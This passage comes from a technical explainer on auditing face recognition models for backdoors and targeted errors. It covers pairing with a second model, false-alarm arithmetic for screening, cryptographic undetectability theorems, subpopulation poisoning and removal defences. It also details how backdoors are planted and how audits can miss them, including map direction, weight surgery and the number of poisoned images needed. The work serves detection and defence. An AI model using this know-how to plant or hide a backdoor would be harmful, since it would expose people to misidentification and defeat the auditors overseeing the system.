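For example, suppose embeddings have two numbers and the reference model's embeddings are the probe model's rotated by a quarter turn, so the map turns (x, y) into (−y, x). A man's photograph gives (3, 4) in the probe model and (−4, 3) in the reference model. The map turns (3, 4) into (−4, 3), which matches the reference embedding, so the score is 1. If he puts on a trigger that makes the probe model output a victim's embedding, (4, −3), the map turns this into (3, 4). The reference model still gives (−4,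 3), so the score falls to 0.

The photographs used to train the map do not need to be labelled with people's names. Unnervik and colleagues took theirs from Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ), a collection of about 70,000 unlabelled faces. About 13,000 images were enough, and training took seconds on an ordinary graphics processor.

Such a simple map works because different face models learn similar arrangements of people. *Canonical Face Embeddings* (McNeely-White, Sattelberg and colleagues, 2021) compared ten public models with different architectures, training data and training methods. At a false match rate (FMR) of 1%, the models matched 96% of same-person pairs on average. The average was 95% when the two embeddings in each pair came from different models and a linear map converted one model's embeddings to the other's space. It was 91% when the map could only rotate the space. However, some of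 the maps failed at stricter thresholds, and a border gate uses a much stricter one.

### How many triggers pairing caught

Unnervik and colleagues trained FaceNet models on CASIA-WebFace, with and without backdoors, and paired them with an unmodified public model from the InsightFace project, which had been trained on about 600,000 people. Each backdoor was one-to-one, with a randomly chosen impostor and victim. The trigger was either a large checkerboard on the cheek or a small white square around a black pixel in the middle of the face.

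The small trigger was hard to plant. Its attack success rate averaged 39%, compared with 99% for the large one. The researchers kept only networks that scored at least 80% on four measures: general accuracy, attack success, and accuracy on the impostor and on the victim without the trigger. This left 23 networks with the large trigger and 6 with the small one.

They set the threshold to flag a chosen share of clean FFHQ photographs. The table shows how many triggered photographs the pairs missed, for both triggers and five combinations of models. The last column is a control, in which neither model had a backdoor.

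| Clean photographs flagged | Triggers missed, best case | Triggers missed, average | Triggers missed, worst case | Triggered photographs flagged by clean pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 4.0% | 12.8% | 13.3% to 31.1% |
| 1% | 0.6% | 22.1% | 49.3% | 0% to 4.2% |
| 0.1% | 14.5% | 58.6% | 91.3% | 0% |

Pairing the model with a second one missed more than half of the triggers on average at the strictest setting. The loosest setting caught nearly all of them, but at an airport it would also stop 5,000 of every 100,000 honest travellers.

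The last column shows that the real number of false alarms can be even higher. With no backdoor present, a threshold meant to flag 5% of photographs flagged up to 31%. The patterns covered part of the face, and the photographs came from CASIA-WebFace, while the threshold had been set on a different collection. Either difference could lower the scores. An auditor screening passport photographs should therefore set the threshold on other passport photographs.

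Unnervik and colleagues suggest that a more successful backdoor is easier to detect this way. A perfect one-to-one backdoor gives the victim's embedding, while the second model still gives the impostor's, so the score is as low as for photographs of two different people. A partly successful backdoor gives an embedding between the two. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it. They hoped to do so with better backdoors.

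Their close examination of one backdoored FaceNet is directly relevant to targeted errors. The model disagreed with the second one on the impostor's photographs even without the trigger, though less than with it. Planting the backdoor had damaged the model's representation of that one person. Pairing can therefore detect an error on someone's ordinary face, at least when the error is a side effect of training.

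### Whether one model must be clean

Researchers disagree about the assumptions behind pairing. Le Roux and colleagues write that at least one of the models must be known to be benign, which they doubt is realistic for a deployed system. They expected pairing to work against all-to-one backdoors too, but did not test this.

Unnervik and colleagues do not make this assumption, and their results suggest it is unnecessary. When both models were FaceNets with different backdoors, pairing missed 2.0% of large triggers and 3.6% of small ones at the 5% setting. At the 1% setting, it missed 31.2% of large triggers and 12.2% of small ones. Pairs with one clean model gave similar results. The trigger for one backdoor does not activate the other, so the second model processes the photograph as a clean model would.

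The auditor needs a clean model to decide which model is at fault, because a low score shows only that the two disagree. If the auditor trusts one of them, the other must be wrong. Otherwise the auditor needs a third model, which the researchers propose as future work. If the second and third models agree and the suspect model disagrees with both, the suspect model is probably at fault.

Pairing fails if both models contain the same backdoor, with the same impostor, victim and trigger. Unnervik argues that getting the two models from separate suppliers makes this unlikely. He also concedes that pairing cannot prove a model free of backdoors, since it detects a backdoor only when someone uses the trigger.

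### How a hidden person would score

A shattered class has no trigger, so ordinary photographs of the target should be enough to cause a disagreement. How large it should be follows from the geometry that Zehavi and colleagues worked out, in which weight surgery shortens an embedding e of length 1 at latitude φ to a vector Pe of length cos φ. Suppose the second model's space is an exact rotation of the original one. The map can undo the rotation but cannot restore the missing direction, so the score is the cosine between what is left of the embedding and the whole of it:

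cos(Pe, e) = cos φ

At the pairwise similarity of 0.70 used earlier, the target's score is √0.30, or 0.55. An unrelated person's score is about 0.999. The score is lower for people the original model recognised well. It would be 0.32 at an original similarity of 0.90, and 0.71 at 0.50.

This calculation assumes that the map runs from the suspect model to the second one. A map from the second model to the suspect one can hide the error. Weight surgery is a linear change, so a linear map from clean embeddings to altered ones can learn to remove the same direction. If the models otherwise agreed perfectly, the target's mapped and actual embeddings would then be identical.

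Real models never agree perfectly, which lowers everyone's score. The table also gives the expected scores if ordinary photographs score 0.80. These assume that the part of the embedding the two models don't share is random.

| Person | Direction of the map | Score if the models otherwise agree perfectly | Score if ordinary photographs score 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated person | Either | 1.00 | 0.80 |
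| Shattered class | Suspect to second model | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Shattered class | Second model to suspect | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Merged classes | Suspect to second model | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Merged classes | Second model to suspect | 1.00 | 0.73 |

An auditor looking for targeted errors should therefore map from the suspect model to the second one. The published tests do not show that the direction matters, because a trigger has a strongly nonlinear effect that no linear map can copy in either direction. The worst result in those tests came from mapping in this recommended direction, from a backdoored FaceNet to InsightFace.

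Merged classes should be harder to find than a shattered class, because each person loses less of their embedding. Stretching the space to tighten the merged cone should not change the score, because the map from the suspect model can undo the stretching.

In every row, the score is also well above that of a perfect backdoor, which is close to 0. The detection rates measured with triggers may therefore be too high for targeted errors. No published experiment appears to have paired a model altered by weight surgery with another model.

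### Later comparisons between models

Later work has compared models in other ways, sometimes without relying on a fixed trigger pattern. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2026) covers backdoors that respond to natural images of an unexpected kind. The attacker trains the model to assign these images to one of its ordinary classes, so they share no pattern that a search could reconstruct.

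In the proposed scenario, a consumer protection authority orders a model from a supplier and specifies the training data and method. The authority also trains its own pool of fewer than 30 clean and backdoored models, which it uses to set a threshold. It then computes the median distance between the supplier's model and the clean ones, and flags the supplier's model if this distance is above the threshold.

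The distance between the models depends on which images the authority uses to compare them. Ordinary photographs may never activate the backdoor, so the best version of the method generates images from the suspect model and makes them differ from ordinary ones. The authority also asks the supplier to use adversarial training, which is training on images altered to cause mistakes. This version could often separate clean and backdoored models completely.

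The experiments used image classifiers with a fixed list of classes. The authority also has to know how the supplier trained the model. An attacker could pass the test and then apply weight surgery to the copy a customer receives. Even if the authority tested the altered copy, an error on one person might add very little to a distance averaged over many images.

*Lie Detector* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compares models from two independent suppliers without assuming that either is clean. It measures their similarity with centred kernel alignment, which tabulates how similar each pair of images in a set is in each model, then checks how well the two tables agree. Rotating an embedding space does not change its table, so no map between the two spaces is needed. But the detector still searches for a trigger, in the form of a mask and pattern that make the models differ as much as possible.

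An auditor could use such tables without that search, but would have to inspect individual entries. If 10 of 10,000 photographs show a shattered person, only 45 of about 50 million pairs compare two photographs of that person. The similarities of those 45 pairs would all fall sharply in the altered model, but the overall agreement between the tables would hardly change.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) uses the same kind of signal as pairing, but for language models. The signal is whatever a map between two models' activations cannot explain, and in that paper it comes from nonlinear behaviour around a trigger. Weight surgery on a face model produces no such behaviour, which is another reason to choose the direction of the map carefully.

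### Screening a million faces

Because a targeted error needs no trigger, an auditor could run pairing on stored photographs before the model goes into use. One photograph per person is enough for a first pass, whereas measuring someone's false non-match rate (FNMR) takes at least two. The photographs do not need to be labeled with names, so the auditor could use any large collection that might include the target.

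The difficulty is the number of false alarms. With one photograph for each of a million people, the three thresholds flag 50,000, 10,000 and 1,000 unaffected people. The auditor can shorten these lists by collecting more photographs of the people flagged and keeping only the people whose photographs are all flagged. The last column of the table uses the average detection rates from the tests with triggers, so it is only a rough guide for a shattered class.

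| Clean photographs flagged | Unaffected people flagged on one photograph | Unaffected people flagged on three out of three | Chance that the target is flagged on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 125 | 88% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 | 47% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.001 | 7% |

With several photographs of each person, the loosest threshold works best. It produces the most false alarms at first, but later photographs remove most of them, whereas a target missed by a strict threshold may never return to the list. At the 5% setting, flagging people when the two models disagree on at least four out of five photographs would catch the target about 98% of the time and leave about 30 unaffected people on the list.

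These figures assume independent results, but naturally hard faces will cause repeated false alarms, as they do in FNMR tests. A third model can help, because a face that is hard for every model should produce disagreement between all three. The auditor can then measure the FNMR of the few people for whom the other two models agree and the suspect model differs.

If the collection has several photographs of each person but no names, the auditor can use the second model to sort the photographs by person, then compare these groups with the suspect model's match decisions. If a class is shattered, the suspect model would fail to match photographs within one group, and if two classes are merged, it would match photographs from two different groups. This comparison needs neither a map nor access to embeddings, but any mistakes the second model makes in sorting carry over into the results.

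Lookalikes should cause fewer false alarms in this search than in a search with one model, because two good models would usually both mistake one identical twin for the other.

### Choosing the second model

The auditor wants a second model that resembles the suspect in everything except the planted error. In the pairing experiments, the best results came from pairs of FaceNets with the same architecture and training data, where only one of the two had a backdoor. At the 1% setting, these pairs missed at most 1.5% of the large triggers. Pairs of FaceNet and InsightFace missed 36.6% or 49.3%, depending on the direction of the map.

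Similar models are also more likely to share a flaw. If two developers train on the same poisoned collection, both models may learn the same backdoor, in which case comparing them will not reveal it. Many public models share training data. McNeely-White and colleagues compared ten models, and in at least six of the 45 possible pairs, both models were trained on the same collection.

For weight surgery, which an attacker performs after training, shared ancestry matters more than shared training data. If the second model is a fine-tuned copy of the altered file, both models lack the same direction and will give matching results for the target. A clean original would be the best second model, since ordinary photographs should score close to 1 and even merged classes should stand out at 0.81. An auditor with white-box access to both could subtract their weights, but comparison with the original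 also works for a customer who receives only embeddings.

Comparing two models of separate ancestry can still miss a backdoor if an attacker has planted it in both. Unnervik and colleagues point out that this would be hard to do when the models come from different suppliers. Weight surgery makes the technical part easy, because the attacker can use the same photographs of the target for both models, but the attacker would still have to get both altered files to the same auditor.

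Unrelated models can differ greatly even when neither has been tampered with. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, the weakest of the ten models in *Canonical Face Embeddings* matched 70% of same-person pairs and the strongest matched 97%. A weak second model will often disagree with an accurate suspect model because the second model is wrong.

Accuracy alone does not show whether two models will pair well. McNeely-White and colleagues studied two nearly identical models from one project that had almost the same accuracy at an FMR of 1%. At each training step, one model compared each face with everyone in the training data, and the other compared it with a random 10% of those people. The first mapped well to other models, while the second mapped poorly to several. Before screening anyone, an auditor should try the map on ordinary photographs that were not used to train it. If many of them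 score as low as a hidden person would, the auditor needs a different second model.

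## What proofs say about the limits of detection

Every detection method has missed some alterations in experiments, but a better method might have found them. For some kinds of model, however, cryptographers have proved that an attacker could plant a backdoor that no practical method will ever find. These proofs concern backdoors with triggers and do not carry over to errors on a person's ordinary photographs.

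### Detection as a game

The proofs treat detection as a game. A referee tosses a coin and gives the auditor either a model from an honest training procedure or one from the attacker's procedure. The auditor examines the model and answers "clean" or "altered". The auditor's advantage is:

advantage = | P("altered" when the model is altered) − P("altered" when the model is clean) |

An auditor who guesses has an advantage of 0, and one who is always right has an advantage of 1. An auditor who answers "altered" for 60% of altered models and 50% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.10 and is right 55% of the time.

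*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) calls a backdoor undetectable if every efficient auditor has only a negligible advantage. "Efficient" and "negligible" are defined in terms of a security parameter n, such as the length of the attacker's secret key. An efficient auditor's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. A negligible advantage shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n. For example, when n is 100, 1/n is 1%, while 2⁻ⁿ, which is negligible, is less than 10⁻³⁰.

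A backdoor is black-box undetectable if an auditor who can only query the model has a negligible advantage in telling it from a clean one, and white-box undetectable if this holds even for an auditor who can read every weight. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a much weaker version for an auditor who sees only summary statistics, such as average accuracy, which may differ between the two models by a small fixed amount. Weight surgery comes close to meeting this weak version, since it barely changes average accuracy.

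### What the theorems prove

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can add a black-box undetectable backdoor to any model. Like much of modern cryptography, the proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Someone with the secret key can slightly change any input and choose the model's output. Without the key, no efficient auditor can find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original, even by comparing the two models' outputs. Seeing earlier triggered inputs would not help anyone without the key make new ones. Reading the weights might reveal that this backdoor exists, because the researchers did not try to hide it there, but it would not reveal how to activate it.

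The white-box theorem covers a much narrower class of models, random Fourier feature networks. These have one hidden layer of fixed random weights, and training adjusts only the output layer. An attacker who controls the random numbers can plant a backdoor that no efficient auditor can detect, even with all the weights and training data. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard even for quantum computers. An efficient analysis of the weights, such as spectral signatures, could detect the backdoor in these models only if it also solved those lattice problems.

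Goldwasser and colleagues proved a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. That proof assumes it is hard to find a faint pattern confined to a few coordinates of random data. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that the auditor's advantage in this result shrinks towards zero, but not fast enough to count as negligible.

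The first white-box results covered only networks with one hidden layer. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended white-box undetectability to a class of deep networks and removed the limit on the auditor's computing power. If the first layer turns n numbers into m, no auditor's advantage in telling a backdoored network from a clean one can exceed about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For a first layer with 40,000 inputs and 400 outputs, √(m/n) is 0.10.

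The bound shrinks slowly, and the researchers showed that a simple test nearly reaches it. They demonstrated this on small pictures of clothing with 784 inputs and 256 outputs, for which √(m/n) is 0.57, so the formula guarantees little at that size. They left the exact figure for future work.

The key to this backdoor also lets its holder change any input so that the output stays unusually close to the original. Under a lattice assumption, it is hard to find any pair of inputs with comparably close outputs without the key. In a face extractor, the attacker would have two versions of one photograph with almost identical embeddings. The theorem does not show that the attacker could make two chosen people match, and Bogdanov and colleagues leave open whether stronger forms of control are possible.

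The networks must also meet three conditions. The first layer must be random and untrained, and its output must be shorter than its input. The later layers must roughly preserve distances, which rules out any further shortening. The inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range, as image pixels are. Ordinary face extractors fail the first two conditions because their first layer is trained and some later layers, such as FaceNet's last one, shorten the data.

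| Theorem | Models covered | What the auditor sees | Assumption behind undetectability | Auditor's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, black-box | Any | Outputs only | One-way functions exist | Negligible |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, Fourier features | One random hidden layer | Weights and training data | Lattice problems are hard | Negligible |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, ReLU | One random hidden layer | Weights and training data | Faint sparse patterns are hard to find | Shrinks towards 0 |
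| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks that meet three conditions | All the weights | None | At most about √(m/n) |

*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland et al., 2026) reports experiments that found no detectable difference between clean and backdoored models. Eggen and colleagues built a related backdoor for modern image classifiers and conjectured, but did not prove, that it is undetectable.

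### Why ordinary photographs are different

A backdoor is undetectable only if an auditor will practically never find a triggering input by chance. In a simple example from Goldwasser and colleagues, an arbitrary input activates the backdoor with probability 2⁻ⁿ. If n is 2,048, for example, that probability has more than 600 zeros after the decimal point.

The target of a shattered class may be one person among a million, but almost any two photographs of that person from separate occasions reveal the error, and obtaining them requires no secret key. Holiday pictures taken by a friend would work, and photographs of an identical twin probably would too.

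With only black-box access and five independent pairs of the target's photographs, an auditor who uses the earlier rule of at least four failures gets an advantage of about 0.99.

An auditor who does not know the target and tests 10,000 random people out of a million has an advantage of only about 0.01. Cryptographers would not call this negligible, because it shrinks only in inverse proportion to the population, but it is of little use to a passport office. Goldwasser and colleagues remark that random spot checks miss errors on rare inputs, but this is a point about sampling that does not depend on their theorems.

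The white-box game also doesn't cover auditors who have the original weights. In the game, the clean model comes from a separate run of the honest procedure, so the auditor has no original to subtract. A buyer who knows which public model a supplier edited is in a stronger position, because they can subtract its weights from the supplier's.

It remains an open question whether an auditor who has the weights, but neither the original model nor the target's photographs, can detect a backdoor. Bogdanov and colleagues note that Zehavi and colleagues offer no rigorous guarantee against general forms of detection. The variant of weight surgery that passes the rank test might fail some other test, but no theorem guarantees that such a test exists.

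### Whether it errs, and on whom

An auditor can directly measure whether a model errs on ordinary photographs of one named person. The theorems don't limit that measurement, but they do limit what the auditor can conclude about altered photographs. A model could recognise an employee in every test and still fail when someone uses a key to alter the employee's picture.

The theorems address one version of a broader question, whether the model errs on anyone at all. If an efficient test could certify that a model had no planted error on any possible input, an auditor could use it to win the game, so no such test exists for the models the theorems cover, if their assumptions hold. A test that certified only the absence of errors on ordinary photographs remains possible, but it would need photographs of everyone who matters or some way to deduce the error from the weights.

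The theorems do not help identify who is affected, because the backdoors they describe work on any input and have no particular victim. For a targeted error made by weight surgery, comparing the model's weights with the original weights and searching a gallery may identify the person affected.

Auditors may also want to know what activates a backdoor. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that an auditor with white-box access and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct the attacker's rule if it entered the model only through the labels of poisoned training data. This is possible because training that successfully installs a rule is itself a way of learning that rule, and the auditor can repeat the training.

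Kaneko tested this on language models, and the result concerns reconstruction, not detection. For a targeted error, the rule would be whether a photograph shows the target, and an auditor who already had photographs labelled that way would know who was affected. The result does not cover weight surgery, which changes the weights directly.

### Poisoning aimed at a group

A different line of research studies errors on natural inputs. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, considered an attacker who adds poisoned training data to make a classifier fail on one group of people or objects. They measured success by the target damage:

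target damage = P(poisoned model errs | in the group) − P(clean model errs | in the group)

Collateral damage is the same difference for everyone outside the group. *Fragile Giants* (2024) distinguishes a subpopulation attack from an attack on known samples because the attacker targets a whole distribution of inputs. All possible photographs of one person form such a distribution, so shattering a class resembles a subpopulation attack on a group containing one person.

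Jagielski and colleagues ran their face experiments on models that classified gender, not identity. In one experiment, adding about 29 poisoned images to a training set of 7,000 raised the error rate in one group by 50 percentage points. Across the five most damaged groups, the error rate rose by an average of 38.5 points inside the group and 2.9 points outside it. Weight surgery that stopped a model from matching different photos of one person caused only about a hundredth as much damage outside its target.

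Existing defences gave mixed results. In one test, activation clustering found all the poisoned images, but it removed 25.7% of the data and reduced the target damage only from 22.2 to 18.8 points. Spectral signatures found 45% of the poisoned images, and the damage rose to 29.0 points. TRIM, which discards training examples with large errors, removed almost all of the 48 points of damage in one group but left the 24 points in another nearly unchanged.

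Jagielski and colleagues also proved that some learning algorithms cannot resist such attacks. Their theorem assumes that the data consists of k non-overlapping groups and that each example has one of two labels. The algorithm correctly identifies each example's group and gives every example in a group that group's majority label, ignoring the other groups.

If n training examples are divided into k groups, the smallest group has at most n/k examples. An attacker can copy that group's examples and give the copies the opposite labels. The data then support both labels equally, so the learner cannot determine which half is genuine. With 1,000 examples in five groups, the attacker needs at most 200 poisoned examples. If the smallest group makes up 1% of the population, about 20 are enough with at least 99.3% probability.

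If each person were a group, a collection of ten million images of 100,000 people would include at least one person with at most 100 images. About 100 poisoned images would then be enough to attack that person. Real face extractors only partly fit the theorem's assumptions, because they distinguish thousands of people instead of two labels, and what they learn from one person's images affects how they represent others. Some simpler methods, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers, make separate decisions for each group, and there is some evidence that neural networks behave similarly. However, in the experiments no group's accuracy fell to zero, even with twice as many poisoned examples as genuine ones. The theorem also does not cover a target who is absent from the training data, as most people are in open-set recognition.

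More importantly for an auditor, the theorem concerns what an algorithm can learn from untrusted labels. Someone with trusted labels can still measure the finished model's errors. Jagielski and colleagues note that a varied and carefully annotated validation set could reveal the attack if its makers know which groups are at risk. For a face recognition model, this means testing accuracy separately for each person.

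### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Even if detection is impossible, a user might still be able to disable a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss three ways to do this without first showing that one exists.

One defense is to smooth the model at run time by adding random noise to many copies of an input and averaging the outputs. Two inputs that differ by much less than the noise then receive nearly the same output, so a small trigger loses its effect. The user has to know roughly how large the trigger could be, because stronger noise lowers accuracy and an attacker who knows the noise level can choose a larger trigger.

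Smoothing would probably not restore recognition of a shattered person. Noisy copies of that person's photograph still show that person, so the model would scatter them too. The theorem behind the method guarantees only that the smoothed model is about as accurate overall as the original, and the original already fails on this person.

Verified training guards against tampering at an earlier stage, by having the supplier prove mathematically that it ran the agreed training procedure on the agreed data. The proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, because tampering with those alone is enough to plant the white-box backdoors. A buyer who also checked that the delivered weights matched those in the proof could rule out weight surgery after training. Errors that came from the agreed data would remain. Producing the proof takes much more computation than training alone. The approach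 is better suited to a supplier who only provides computing power than to one who designs the training.

The remaining option is to train the delivered model further. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this can fail completely, because an attacker can rewrite any network, with one extra layer, so that it gives the same outputs but ordinary gradient-based training never changes its weights. A buyer could notice the extra layer or see that training had no effect. Weight surgery adds no layer and does not protect its edit from further training.

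A little further training could still make matters worse for the auditor by hiding the evidence before it repairs the error. Suppose that training restores the layer's response along the missing direction to a fraction s of its former strength. If the target's photographs originally had a similarity of 0.70, it would now be:

similarity = 0.70s² / (0.70s² + 0.30)

At s = 0.1, the layer has full rank again and passes the rank test, but the similarity is only 0.02. At s = 0.5, the similarity is 0.37. Typical photographs of the target don't pass a match threshold of 0.50 until the response recovers to about two thirds of its former strength.

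Replacing the last layer entirely is more promising. The buyer could start that layer from random weights and train it on trusted photographs of thousands of people, without knowing who the target is. The earlier layers still group the target's photographs together, so a new last layer should treat the target like any other person it has never seen. It should also separate two merged people. In FaceNet, this means retraining about 3% of the weights. The idea follows from how weight surgery works, but it is untested, and a small training set could lower accuracy for everyone. A new last layer would not undo changes to earlier layers, such as those Öztürk and colleagues made when they trained a model to forget people.
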